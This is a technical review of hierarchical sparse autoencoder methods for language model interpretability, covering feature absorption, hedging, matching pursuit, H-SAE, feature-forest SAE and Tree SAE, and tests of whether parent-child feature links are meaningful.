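Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 features to a trained autoencoder and continuing to train it, alongside a copy without the extra features. If an old feature had mixed in a direction that now has its own feature, its decoder vector should lose that component. They measured how far the old vectors moved along the new ones, beyond what would be expected from random vectors. Hedging was much stronger in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but was still present at 65,536, the largest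 size they tested. In a separate trial with one added feature, the new feature responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that changed most responded to "rel", the HTML attribute used in such links.

The smallest dictionary in Bussmann and colleagues' Gemma experiment has 2,048 features, well within the range where hedging is strong. Nesting therefore reduces absorption but increases hedging. *Feature Hedging* proposes to balance the two by giving the inner reconstructions less weight in the loss. This can work because absorption subtracts child directions from the parent's encoder vector, while hedging adds them. In an artificial example with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary made the two effects nearly cancel. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each dictionary about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved several measures,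 including feature splitting. However, two measures that should agree moved in opposite directions, which Chanin and colleagues could not fully explain. They do not expect any single set of weights to suit every feature.

Hedging could also put false links into a tree. Suppose an inner feature mainly responds to one topic but includes a little of a second topic that often occurs with it. The feature may then fire weakly wherever the second topic appears. If the larger dictionary has a clean feature for the second topic, a tree built by coverage makes the first feature its parent, although neither topic is broader than the other. A heavy sparsity penalty can prevent this when the correlation is weak. Hedging might explain why Cao and colleagues' time-words feature fires weakly on party names, since it came from an autoencoder with a nested loss.

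### Choosing features one at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, change the encoder instead of the loss. A standard encoder scores all features against the activation at once. Theirs uses matching pursuit, a method from signal processing that *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) traces to Mallat and Zhang in 1993. It works in steps:

1. Start with a remainder r equal to the activation.
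2. Find the feature whose vector d, of length 1, has the largest product d · r.
3. Let that feature fire at strength d · r, and subtract (d · r)d from the remainder.
4. Repeat with the new remainder, up to a fixed number of steps.

If an activation consists of 3 units of a punctuation direction and 1 unit of a comma direction, at right angles to each other, a dictionary with a feature for each will select punctuation first and comma second. After each step, the remainder is at right angles to the feature just selected, so the next selection depends on what that feature left unexplained. The error can't increase with further steps, so a researcher can use more features after training than during it. A top-k autoencoder's error can increase when it uses more features than it did in training.

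Costa and colleagues aim for what they call conditional orthogonality, in which decoder vectors from different levels of a hierarchy are at right angles, while vectors on the same level may overlap. They base this on a finding by Park and colleagues that language models tend to represent parent and child concepts in orthogonal directions. The algorithm doesn't guarantee conditional orthogonality, because it makes the remainder orthogonal only to the most recent feature and doesn't assign features to levels. In tests on vision models, the features that fired together did overlap less than in standard autoencoders, although the dictionary as a whole overlapped more.

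On an artificial tree adapted from Bussmann and colleagues, standard autoencoders showed absorption. The nested autoencoder kept parent and child features separate, but its vectors for sibling features pointed partly away from each other. Hedging could produce this effect, because if a parent's vector contains a little of every child, each child's vector has to cancel its siblings' shares. Matching pursuit recovered both levels correctly as long as the true sibling directions overlapped only moderately. Most of the other evidence for matching pursuit comes from vision models, where it reconstructed activations better than other designs at a similar L0. Costa and colleagues present their matching pursuit autoencoder as a tool for studying hierarchical structure and do not claim that it is better in general.

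Cao and colleagues tested matching pursuit on a language model, GPT-2 Small, with less favourable results. It again gave the best reconstruction, but it did significantly worse than ordinary top-k on absorption and splitting, and its features were less interpretable. Cao and colleagues were arguing for their own architecture, and matching pursuit might have done better with a different setup.

A simple example still gives reason to take the result seriously. Suppose the dictionary contains the dogs vector u and an absorbed corgi vector, (u + v)/√2. For a corgi, with activation u + v, the dogs feature scores 1 and the corgi feature scores 1.41. The algorithm picks the corgi feature first, which accounts for the whole activation, so the dogs feature never fires. Choosing features one at a time doesn't undo absorption once such a vector exists. The artificial tree may hide this problem because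 few directions are present at once, so saving a step brings little benefit. In a language model, the autoencoder can use the saved step to represent something else in the token.

### Levels without links

Neither method assigns narrow features to particular broad ones. A nested dictionary shows only the smallest inner dictionary that contains a feature, so a feature in the second block has no particular parent in the first. Matching pursuit selects features in an order that can change from one token to the next. Cao and colleagues make the same criticism of both designs.

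Bussmann and colleagues used the post-hoc method to draw the trees in their viewer. They scored pairs of features by masked cosine similarity on the child's tokens, multiplied by the child's maximum firing strength divided by the parent's, and kept pairs that scored at least 0.6. Many features still had several parents, which often produced a network, so they kept only the best parent for each feature to make a tree. They describe the trees as a way to find groups of features that may show absorption, and warn against reading them as a full picture of the model's structure.

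## How do architectures with built-in parent and child features work?

A nested dictionary contains both broad and narrow features, but it doesn't record which narrow feature belongs to which broad one. Three architectures build these links into the autoencoder. In H-SAE, which Muchane and colleagues published in June 2025, each broad feature has its own small autoencoder. Luo and colleagues (February 2026) train four dictionaries together and link features in each to features in the next smaller one. They call this design HSAE, but it is called the feature-forest SAE here to avoid confusion with H-SAE. In Tree SAE, which Cao and colleagues published in May 2026, all features belong to one dictionary, and a child feature can fire only if its parent does.

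H-SAE and Tree SAE add the contributions of parent and child to reconstruct an activation. For the comma in the earlier examples, the parent can supply the 3 units of the punctuation direction and the child the 1 unit of the comma direction. In the feature-forest SAE, parent and child belong to different dictionaries, and each dictionary has to reconstruct the whole activation, so the comma feature must also include the punctuation direction unless another feature in its dictionary supplies it.

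### An autoencoder inside each feature

H-SAE begins as an ordinary top-k autoencoder, whose features serve as the parents. Each parent also has three parts of its own:

- a matrix V that compresses the activation from 2,304 numbers to 4 or 8
- a small autoencoder whose 16 or 64 features are the parent's children
- a matrix U that expands the small autoencoder's output back to 2,304 numbers

The compression follows a finding by Park and colleagues that language models represent the members of a category, such as dog breeds, in a low-dimensional subspace. For an activation x, H-SAE works in four steps:

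1. Score all parents on x and keep the k highest. Muchane and colleagues set k to 32.
2. For each active parent, compress x with that parent's V.
3. Score the parent's children on the compressed activation and keep only the highest.
4. Expand that child's contribution with U and add it to the parent's.

The reconstruction is

x̂ = Σⱼ (fⱼdⱼ + UⱼSⱼ(Vⱼx))

where the sum runs over the active parents and Sⱼ is the small autoencoder of parent j.

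In a toy layer with three neurons, a dogs feature has (1, 0, 0) as both its encoder and decoder vector. Its V keeps only the second and third neurons. Its children are corgi, with vector (1, 0), and greyhound, with vector (0, 1). At the activation (3, 1, 0.5), the dogs feature fires at 3 and contributes (3, 0, 0). The compressed activation is (1, 0.5), so corgi scores 1 and greyhound scores 0.5. H-SAE keeps corgi, the higher-scoring child, which adds (0, 1, 0) and brings the reconstruction to (3, 1, 0). The squared error is 0.25, compared with 1.25 for the parent alone.

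Allowing only one active child per parent suits dog breeds, because a dog is a corgi or a greyhound but not both. It suits other families less well. For example, the three children of the airports feature mentioned earlier could all apply to the same token, but H-SAE can activate only one of them.

H-SAE also has to select one child feature, even when none fits. The selected child then fires very weakly, sometimes slightly below zero because H-SAE's activation function lets small negative values through. In a test on the vectors that Gemma 2 2B uses to choose its output tokens, a "king" feature fired at 0.53 on the word "Queen", while its selected child fired at about −0.001. A reader of the tree therefore has to look at how strongly a child fires as well as which child it is.

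### How H-SAE is trained, and what it costs

The training loss has four terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + 0.1‖x − x̂ₜ‖² + 0.1·O + 0.001·F

In the second term, x̂ₜ is the reconstruction from the parents alone. Without this term, a parent could just switch its children on and off without carrying any meaning itself. In the toy example, the first two terms come to 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. F is the sum of the firing strengths at both levels.

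The orthogonality penalty O sums the squares of eᵢ · dⱼ over all ordered pairs of different parents, takes the square root of the sum, then divides by the number of pairs, which is m² − m for m parents. It is zero if no parent's encoder vector responds to anything that another parent adds to the reconstruction. Two duplicate "dogs" features would respond to each other's output, so the penalty discourages duplicates.

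Muchane and colleagues hoped that this would produce features that combine freely, but they know of no good way to measure that and are unsure whether it worked. They kept the penalty because it greatly reduced the number of features that never fire. In a smaller experiment on the output-token vectors, they removed the orthogonality penalty, the sparsity penalty, or both, and saw no obvious effect on the features or the hierarchy. They judged this by eye and report no numbers.

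The hierarchy adds little computation because only the small autoencoders of active parents run. Scoring 16,000 parents takes about 37 million multiplications per activation. With 16 children per parent, compressing and expanding for the 32 active parents adds about 0.6 million, and scoring their children adds a few thousand. A flat dictionary with the same total of 272,000 features would need about 17 times as many multiplications for scoring.

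Even at the smaller setting, H-SAE is about five times as large as a flat dictionary with as many features as H-SAE has parents. Each parent's encoder and decoder vectors hold 4,608 numbers, and its two matrices hold another 18,432. However, each training step uses only the active parts.

Muchane and colleagues trained on activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, which they ran on Wikipedia articles. They collected 1 billion activations in total, using only the first 256 tokens of each article, and made four training passes over them. About half came from English articles and the rest from the 128 largest Wikipedias in other languages. The opening of an encyclopedia article usually states what kind of thing its subject is, so this text may favour category features more than ordinary text would.

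### How well H-SAE reconstructs

H-SAE reconstructed activations better than a flat top-k autoencoder with as many features as H-SAE has parents, and the language model predicted text better from H-SAE's reconstructions. With 64 children per parent, H-SAE matched a flat autoencoder that needed four times the computation. Muchane and colleagues call the improvement dramatic, but some of it must come from H-SAE's extra active features. With k set to 32, the flat autoencoder has 32 active features, while H-SAE has 32 active parents and up to 32 active children. A flat autoencoder with k set to 64 would have been a useful additional baseline.

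On the first-letter test, H-SAE showed less absorption than the flat autoencoder, and its absorption rose more slowly as the dictionary grew. Unlike the absorption rate of Chanin and colleagues, the measure used here is the share of first-letter information that a single main feature does not account for, so it also includes partial absorption.

Muchane and colleagues also looked for duplicate features across languages, such as separate features for a French and an English full stop. They had a language model translate 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, and compared the eight strongest features on the last token. English and French shared an average of 3.8 of the eight in H-SAE and 3.1 in the flat autoencoder. For every other pair of languages, the gain was 0.7 to 0.9 features. So H-SAE has fewer duplicates, but most of the strongest features still differ between an English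 passage and its translation.

Some H-SAE features remain hard to interpret, and reconstruction is far from perfect. Muchane and colleagues don't know whether these are limits of sparse autoencoders in general. On the output-token vectors, H-SAE learned meaningful features only after the researchers rescaled the space so that distances better reflected meaning. The main H-SAE uses ordinary distances, so a different measure of reconstruction error might improve it.

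The architecture also fixes every child's parent before training starts. If Stanford belongs under both a "Bay Area" parent and a universities parent, H-SAE has to learn a separate child for each, and nothing in the architecture connects the two.

### Four dictionaries that must agree

The feature-forest SAE consists of four complete autoencoders, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features. Each reconstructs the activation independently and has a target L0 of 50. A feature fires when its score exceeds a learned threshold. Because thresholds alone don't fix the number of active features, training keeps adjusting the weight of the sparsity penalty at each level.

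What ties the levels together is a constraint loss, which compares a parent's contribution with the combined contribution of its children:

‖fₚdₚ − Σ f꜀d꜀‖²

The sum includes all of the parent's children. If a parent contributes (2, 0) and its two children contribute (1.5, 0.5) and (0.3, −0.2), the children's contributions add up to (1.8, 0.3). The difference is (0.2, −0.3), and the constraint loss is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. Luo and colleagues multiply this loss by 0.01, so this parent adds 0.0013 to the total loss. A parent without children adds nothing.

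To see the effect of the constraint in the comma example, suppose the punctuation parent contributes (3, 0) when it fires and the comma child contributes (3, 1).

| Case | Constraint loss |
|---|---|
| Parent and child both fire | 1 |
| Only the child fires | 10 |
| Only the parent fires | 9 |

The loss is lowest when both fire, so it discourages absorption, in which the parent fails to fire when its child does. It also penalizes a parent that fires without any child, which pushes the children to cover everything the parent covers. Human categories don't need to be complete in this way, since a list of dog breeds can be useful with some breeds missing. Even when both features fire, the child's 1 unit of comma detail counts as an error. Weighting the constraint heavily would therefore suppress the detail that makes the child narrower, and Luo and colleagues found that too high a weight reduces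 reconstruction quality.

### Swapping parents for their children

During training, each feature also has a 5% chance of having its contribution to the reconstruction at one level replaced by the sum of its children's contributions. With about 50 active features, this affects two or three of them on a typical token. The swap does little harm if the parent and children contribute nearly the same thing, but if they differ, the reconstruction gets worse and training adjusts them.

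The printed formula reverses the probabilities, so it would keep the parent only 5% of the time. This can't be what Luo and colleagues meant, because they note elsewhere in the paper that the four dictionaries would be independent if the constraint weight and the replacement rate were both zero. That is true only if the rate is the chance of a replacement.

To measure how much each mechanism contributes, they predicted that a parent fires exactly when at least one of its children does, and counted the wrong predictions. Independent dictionaries with links added afterwards had 36.1 errors, and the full method had 21.3. Removing the constraint loss from the full method raised the count to 29.7, while removing random replacement raised it only to 22.2. The constraint loss therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and random replacement adds little once the constraint is in place.

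### Choosing the parents during training

The links change as the features do. Training alternates between two stages:

1. Keep the links fixed and train the four autoencoders for 5,000 steps.
2. Keep the autoencoders fixed and reassign the parents. Each feature gets the feature in the next smaller dictionary whose encoder vector has the highest cosine similarity with its own. The 20% with the lowest similarity get no parent.

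The data consist of 100 million activations from layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, recorded as the model processed MiniPile, a varied collection of text. At 1,024 activations per step, a single pass takes about 98,000 steps. That is enough for about 19 reassignments, and a feature can change its parent at each one.

The two stages can reinforce each other. The constraint loss pulls a feature and its parent together, which can make that parent the best match again at the next reassignment. Even an arbitrary first link might become permanent this way, and the fixed 20% cut-off does not prevent this.

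Training the four levels took about 6 hours on Nvidia A800 GPUs. Luo and colleagues describe the overhead compared with four independent autoencoders as modest. It comes from computing the constraint loss and looking up scattered groups of children in memory.

### What the constraint costs in quality

Luo and colleagues compared each level, treated as a separate autoencoder, with an independently trained autoencoder of the same size. They scored absorption from 0 to 1, where a higher score means less absorption.

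| Features | Variance explained, feature-forest | Variance explained, baseline | Absorption score, feature-forest | Absorption score, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.612 | 0.613 | 0.983 | 0.988 |
| 4,096 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 0.981 | 0.974 |
| 8,192 | 0.685 | 0.684 | 0.951 | 0.901 |
| 16,384 | 0.710 | 0.712 | 0.922 | 0.844 |

The links barely reduce reconstruction quality. Variance explained stayed within 0.002 of the baseline in further tests on layers 6 and 20 of the same model, on Qwen3-4B, and at L0 values of 80 and 100.

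Absorption is low in small dictionaries with or without links. In the largest dictionary, the share of first-letter information lost to absorption is 0.078 with links and 0.156 without. The constraint loss may explain the difference. If a feature for words starting with S fires on "short" in one dictionary, its children in the next have to match that contribution. If an S feature in the next dictionary doesn't fire on "short" because a more specific feature does, the contributions don't match, unless the specific feature is also a child of the same parent. Luo and colleagues didn't set out to reduce absorption and suggest only that hierarchical structure may help in general.

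The feature-forest SAE had mixed results on other measures of feature quality. RAVEL tests whether editing features can change one fact about something, such as a city's country, without changing others. The feature-forest SAE did slightly worse than the baseline at three of the four sizes and tied with it at the fourth. On a test of removing a misleading cue from a classifier, it did better than the baseline at the smallest size and slightly worse at the other three.

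Luo and colleagues name two main limitations of their method. The number of levels is fixed in advance, although some subjects may need more levels than others. Parent and child features also activate separately in some cases, and it is unclear whether the method causes this or those activations are simply not hierarchical.

### One dictionary with gates

Tree SAE puts all its features into a single dictionary with two or four layers. These are layers of the feature hierarchy, not of the language model. The two-layer version has 6,144 features in the first layer and 18,432 in the second. The four-layer version has 1,536, 3,072, 9,216 and 10,752 features, in order. A feature's parent can be in any earlier layer or be an artificial root that is always active.

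A gate enforces the links. If a feature's parent is the root, it fires as in an ordinary autoencoder. Otherwise its firing fᵢ becomes

fᵢ* = fᵢ if the parent's own gated firing is above zero, and 0 if not

A feature in the fourth layer can fire only if every feature above it in the tree is active, because each parent has to pass its own gate first.

The gate doesn't require the parent's meaning to be related to the child's. To relate their meanings, Cao and colleagues rely on the same loss that Bussmann and colleagues use for nested dictionaries. Here the loss adds up the reconstruction errors from using the first layer alone, the first two layers, and so on.

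Cao and colleagues prove a result for the simplest case, in which one parent and one child respond to the same concept. Suppose their decoder vectors are perpendicular, and let p and c be the cosine similarities of the parent's and child's vectors with the concept's true direction. With optimal firing strengths, an ordinary loss is 1 − p² − c², and the summed loss is 2 − 2p² − c².

| Case | p | c | Ordinary loss | Summed loss |
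|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent unrelated to the concept | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parent and child share the concept | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Parent represents the concept alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary loss doesn't distinguish between these cases. The summed loss penalizes an unrelated parent, because the first layer has to reconstruct the activation before the child can contribute. But this loss is lowest when the parent takes over the child's concept completely, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. A parent with several different children can't do this for all of them, because its vector has only one direction. The proof doesn't cover parents with several children, which is the case that matters for a tree.

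### Moving children that never fire

A gated child can rarely fire if its parent rarely fires, and a feature can't learn when it doesn't fire. Cao and colleagues therefore move such children to other parents during training.

Each parent has a capacity, which is the total loss on the tokens where it fires. Capacity is high if the parent fires often or if the reconstruction is poor when it does, so more children could help. If a parent with capacity C has n children, each child's share is C/n. The aim is to make the smallest share as large as possible. A greedy procedure achieves this by assigning each child in turn to the parent with the highest value of C/(n + 1), where n is the number of children it already has. The D'Hondt method uses the same rule to distribute seats in a parliament.

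Suppose three parents have capacities of 12, 7 and 2, and four children are placed one at a time. Each child goes to the parent where its share would be largest, with the share equal to the parent's capacity divided by the number of children it would then have. The first child goes to the parent with capacity 12, which lowers the share available there to 6. The second goes to the parent with capacity 7, which lowers the share there to 3.5. The third and fourth go to the parent with capacity 12, at shares of 6 and 4. The parents end up with three, one and no children, and the smallest share is 4. Giving one of the children to the third parent instead would reduce the smallest share to 2.

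This calculation sets a target number of children for each parent, but only children that haven't fired for 10 million tokens are moved to parents below their target. The first reallocation happens after 3,000 training steps, and the intervals then grow to at most 10,000 steps. A feature that fires less than once in 50,000 tokens can't become a parent. Halfway through training, all children that still aren't firing move to the root, where no gate restricts them.

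The procedure places features without ever comparing their meanings. The feature-forest SAE assigns each child to the parent it most resembles. Tree SAE moves a child that isn't firing to where the error is large, and training then gives it a meaning that suits its new place. A poorly matched child stays where it is as long as it keeps firing. The root takes in features that failed elsewhere, so a feature directly under it isn't necessarily broad.

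### How Tree SAE compares with flat and nested dictionaries

Cao and colleagues trained Tree SAE on 500 million tokens from layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, at L0 values from 32 to 80. Training with 24,576 features took less than three hours on a single A100 GPU. The feature-forest SAE took 6 hours, about twice as long, although the two runs need a similar number of multiplications. Its Gemma activations are three times as wide as GPT-2 Small's, but its training set was a fifth of the size. The constraint loss and the scattered lookups may explain part of the difference.

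Tree SAE reconstructed activations clearly better than the ordinary top-k autoencoder and the nested one, and only matching pursuit did better. This is surprising, because a gate can only prevent features from firing. The gate may help by narrowing what a child feature has to distinguish. A gated corgi feature only has to separate corgis from other dogs, rather than from everything else in the text.

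Tree SAE and the nested autoencoder performed about equally on absorption and splitting, and both did much better than top-k. Cao and colleagues also measured how similar each feature is to its nearest neighbour in the dictionary, since high similarity suggests that features mix the same concepts. Tree SAE did slightly worse than the nested autoencoder on this measure but much better than the other two designs. It beat the nested autoencoder on all three measures with dictionaries of 6,144 features, and the two were about equal with 49,152. The gates therefore reduce absorption little more than the summed loss already does, except in small dictionaries, but they also provide an explicit tree and better reconstruction.

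The main limit is the number of dead features, which is higher than in other autoencoders. The main models use an auxiliary loss to revive dead features only in the first layer, which improves reconstruction but leaves more features dead. In one of the paper's experiments, which used this loss in all layers, reallocation brought the share of dead features close to zero in every layer, compared with 8% in the third layer without reallocation. Cao and colleagues doubt that better reallocation could solve the problem and suggest a softer gate instead.

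Some links also connect features with unrelated meanings despite the summed loss. The method may need adjustment for other models. On Gemma 2 2B, reserving a set number of features for the root and using a weak auxiliary loss in all layers each helped reduce dead features.

### Where absorption can still happen

In H-SAE and Tree SAE, a child feature can fire only when its parent does. This rules out full absorption within a linked pair, but a feature that isn't one of the parent's children can still absorb some of the parent's cases. In H-SAE, for example, one of the 16,000 parents could become a corgi feature whose direction includes the dog direction. The dog feature and all its children would then not fire on corgis. This absorption frees one of the 32 parent slots, so the sparsity limit still encourages it.

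In the two-layer Tree SAE, the gate has no effect on first-layer features, because they have no parent except the root. It affects only second-layer features, which make up less than a fifth of the active features on a typical token. With an L0 of 32, the first layer accounts for 26 of the active features and the second for 6, although the second holds three quarters of the dictionary. At an L0 of 80, the split is 69 to 11. Cao and colleagues took these splits from a trained nested autoencoder to keep the comparison fair.

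The feature-forest SAE has no gate, so a child can be active while its parent is inactive. But each level has its own 50 places for active features, so a parent can stay active on every case its children cover without taking a place from any of them.

Nobody has yet compared the three designs directly. Luo and colleagues and Cao and colleagues each present their architecture as the first of its kind, and neither uses H-SAE as a baseline. The three teams also chose different layers, texts and baselines, so their absorption results can't be used to rank the designs. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) attribute such difficulties to a lack of agreed requirements for a good feature hierarchy. They designed a common test and applied it to current autoencoders trained on images. The features were a reasonable basis for hierarchies,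 but arranging them into a good one was still difficult.

The table sets out how much of each tree its architecture determines in advance.

| Design | Enforced strictly | Only encouraged | Left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-SAE | Two levels; the same number of children for every parent; a child fires only with its parent; one active child per active parent | Parents that reconstruct well alone; parents that don't duplicate each other | How a child's meaning relates to its parent's; whether a narrow concept becomes a parent; copies of a child under several parents |
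| Feature-forest SAE | Four levels; at most one parent, always in the next smaller dictionary; 20% of features without a parent | Children that add up to their parent; parent and child firing together | The number of children per parent; how the children divide up the parent's meaning |
| Tree SAE | A maximum depth; one parent in an earlier layer or the root; a child fires only if every feature above it does | Parents that help to reconstruct the child's concept; more children where the error is large | The number of children per parent; the depth of each branch up to the maximum; what a child comes to mean after its assignment |

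## Does a child firing with its parent make it a kind of the parent?

Corgis are a kind of dog, so a feature for dogs should fire wherever a feature for corgis does. Researchers therefore treat activation coverage, the share of a child's firings on which the parent also fires, as evidence for a parent-child link. But high coverage does not by itself show that the child is a kind of the parent. The parent may cover the child only because it fires on a large part of all text, and in some architectures training itself makes the two fire together.

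### Coverage and base rates

Suppose that in a sample of 100,000 tokens, a child feature fires on 100, a dense candidate parent fires on 20,000, and a narrow one fires on 500.

| Candidate parent | Base rate | Shared tokens expected by chance | Shared tokens found | Coverage | Coverage ÷ base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.2 | 20 | 98 | 0.98 | 4.9 |
| Narrow | 0.005 | 0.5 | 90 | 0.90 | 180 |

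The dense feature's coverage of 0.98 is the highest, but it is only 4.9 times the feature's base rate, while the narrow feature's 0.90 is 180 times its base rate. The dense feature fires on a fifth of all tokens, so it would cover about a fifth of any child's firings by chance.

Dividing by the base rate limits how high a broad feature can score, even when it represents a genuine category. The dense feature could score at most 5, even if it fired on all of the child's tokens. A feature for animals that fires on 2,000 tokens, including all 100 of the child's, would score 50, well below the narrow feature. The ratio is also the same whichever feature is called the parent, so it can't show which is broader.

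Base rates also matter for the feature families in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. Where their score equals coverage, a feature that fires on more than a tenth of the abstracts passes the 0.1 threshold with most children by chance.

Chance still doesn't explain why the dense feature covers 98 of the 100 tokens instead of 20. A likelier reason is that a narrow feature fires on similar tokens. If all 100 are nouns, a dense feature that responds to nouns will cover them all, and it would also cover the tokens of thousands of other narrow features.

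### What dense features respond to

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a feature dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether such features are just noise from training, they removed the directions of an autoencoder's dense features from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B. A new autoencoder trained on what was left learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of non-dense features did not have this effect, so dense features reflect something in the language model.

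Some dense features track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole text. Others affect how certain the model is about the next token, or make next tokens with a particular first letter more or less likely. One such feature, for the letter R, fires on 16% of tokens. None of these features represents a category of things. Another group tracks parts of speech, which are categories of words, so placing a corgi feature under nouns classifies the word "corgi" rather than the animal.

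Some dense features may not even have a fixed meaning. Sun and colleagues describe a pair in layer 12 that, in one text, seems to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer and, in another, healthcare from a press conference. They pushed the model's activations towards one feature or the other and had a language model judge which feature's examples the resulting text resembled. For the 11 pairs with the strongest effects, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that these features have a general meaning that is hard to interpret. If the features have no general meaning, a child can't be a narrower case of them.

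Cao and colleagues found such a false parent in a four-layer Tree SAE. Feature 3098 fires on about 20% of tokens, and its decoder vector lies close to the direction in which the model's activations vary most. They could find no meaning in the tokens it fires on, yet they report that it perfectly covers most of the interpretable narrow features.

### Parents that fire weakly

A false parent doesn't have to be dense. Feature 1343 in a two-layer Tree SAE is the time-words feature mentioned earlier. By coverage, its children include feature 7487, which fires on "Monday", and feature 15275, which fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature fires only weakly on the party names, but coverage counts weak and strong firing equally, so their coverage is perfect too.

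Both examples come from Tree SAE. Cao and colleagues don't state whether the tree had assigned these children to these parents. If it had, the gate guaranteed perfect coverage, so the examples show a weakness of gated training as much as of coverage.

One could require the parent to fire strongly. Grandien and colleagues list seven requirements for a feature hierarchy, including coverage and a check on strength: when parent and child both fire, the parent should usually fire at least as strongly as the child. The party names would probably fail this check, but so would some genuine links. Under partial absorption, a dogs feature may fire on corgis at about a fifth of its normal strength, which looks much like an accidental weak firing.

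A true parent can also have low coverage. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tracks parent and child features for letters in top-k autoencoders with about 65,000 features. For the same pair, coverage is 0.41 at an L0 of 40 and 0.91 at an L0 of 160. With a threshold of 0.9, a researcher would reject the link at the lower L0 and accept it at the higher one, although the language model is the same. At the lower L0, the child often fires when the parent does not, which is called absorption. Some of the increase in coverage may also come from the base rate, since the average feature fires four times as often at an L0 of 160.

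### The reconstruction condition

Cao and colleagues propose a second requirement to go with coverage. The decoder vectors of both parent and child should point towards the concept on which the child fires, so that both help to reconstruct it. With all vectors of length 1, the score is

S = min(d\* · d꜀, d\* · dₚ)

d꜀ and dₚ are the decoder vectors of the child and parent, and d\* is the direction of the child's concept. Taking the smaller of the two values prevents a good child from making up for an unrelated parent.

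Nobody knows d\* in advance, so Cao and colleagues estimate it with a probe, a linear classifier trained to distinguish the language model's activations on tokens where the child fires from its activations on all other tokens. They use the classifier's weights as the estimate. Using the child's encoder vector instead would take less computation, but that vector has low similarity to the parent's decoder vector whether or not the two features are related.

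The earlier dog example shows how the two requirements differ. Suppose the dog direction u and the corgi direction v are at right angles, and the probe finds the direction of u + v.

| Candidate parent of the corgi feature | Child's match with d\* | Parent's match with d\* | Reconstruction score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs feature, no absorption | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Dogs feature, full absorption | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
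| Unrelated dense feature | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Exact copy of the corgi feature | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |

The reconstruction score rules out the dense feature and is unaffected by absorption. If coverage is also required, the absorbed pair is still missed. The copy meets both requirements as easily as the true parent, even though it is no broader than the child.

The results also depend on which direction the probe learns. A classifier needs only v to tell corgis from other dogs, and a probe that points along v has no similarity to the dogs feature. But other dogs are rare in text, so the probe can also use u to exclude everything that isn't a dog. In the examples Cao and colleagues give, parents with a related meaning match the probes well. The time feature matches the probe for "Monday" better than almost any other feature does, but it matches the probe for party names much less well.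 The dense feature 3098 ranks only within about the top 20,000 of 24,576 features at matching the probes for the ten children it covers best.

Similarity to the probe isn't enough alone either. The time feature ranks third in similarity to the "Monday" probe, just behind feature 4002, which fires on "Mon" and "Poly" and seems to represent numerical prefixes. By the reconstruction score alone, feature 4002 would be the better parent for "Monday" because of their shared spelling. Cao and colleagues conclude that coverage is needed to ensure the parent is general enough, though they give no coverage figure for feature 4002.

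### Testing many pairs against probes

To compare autoencoders, Cao and colleagues turned the condition into a test:

1. Pick 100 parents at random from the half of the dictionary that fires more often.
2. Find five children for each parent by masked cosine similarity. For Tree SAE, also take the children that the tree assigns, and match the number of children between the two procedures.
3. Train a probe on each child's firings.
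4. Count the pair as a success if the vectors of parent and child are both among the five in the dictionary closest to the probe.

This is a demanding test for the parent, because a feature chosen at random from a dictionary of 24,576 would be among the five closest about once in 5,000 tries.

Tree SAE had a clearly higher success rate than top-k, nested and matching-pursuit autoencoders, however its parent-child pairs were chosen. Pairs taken from its tree did slightly better than pairs found by masked cosine similarity. Tree SAE also beat the nested autoencoder in dictionaries of about 6,000 and 49,000 features. Cao and colleagues plot the success rates but don't give exact numbers, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps.

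Coverage did better in a related experiment on ordinary top-k autoencoders, where Cao and colleagues applied the same test to the 20 best-covered children of each of 100 parents. Children with higher coverage generally passed more often, at every L0 tested. One parent had five children with coverage above 0.98, and all five had related meanings and matched well. Coverage therefore helps identify which features belong together, though it can be badly wrong about an individual pair.

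The probe learns to predict when the child feature fires, not whether a text is about corgis or Mondays, so the test uses no human categories. If the child fires on a mixture of unrelated tokens, the probe's direction reflects that mixture, and any parent close to that direction passes. Features linked by spelling could also pass. Passing shows that two features are related inside the autoencoder, regardless of how a person would label them.

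Stricter requirements on the features don't guarantee that a child is a kind of its parent. Grandien and colleagues set seven requirements, including that siblings resemble each other and that an active parent usually has an active child. But their hierarchies are meant to include any pair where one concept is more specific than the other, and their running example places "tennis racket" under "tennis". A racket is an aspect of tennis, not a kind of it, so even a tree that met all seven requirements might disagree with a taxonomy.

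### Must the child add something?

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, address the problem of copies. Their method, which allows a feature to have several parents, adds two requirements to coverage. The first compares what the child and its parents contribute to the reconstruction. For a single parent, the score is

1 − (average of ‖f꜀d꜀ − fₚdₚ‖²) / (average of ‖f꜀d꜀‖²)

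where both averages run over the tokens on which the child fires. The second requirement is that adding the child must reduce the reconstruction error by a minimum amount compared with using the parents alone. An exact copy fails here, because it adds nothing that a stronger firing of the parent couldn't supply.

The first score depends on how the autoencoder splits an activation between parent and child. In the earlier comma example, a Tree SAE parent can supply 3 units of punctuation and its child 1 unit of comma detail at right angles to it. The score is then 1 − (9 + 1)/1 = −9, so the link fails any threshold above zero. In the feature-forest SAE, the child must also supply the punctuation direction, so it contributes (3, 1) against the parent's (3, 0), and the score is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. The scores differ even though the language model's activation and the relation between commas and punctuation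 are the same in both cases.

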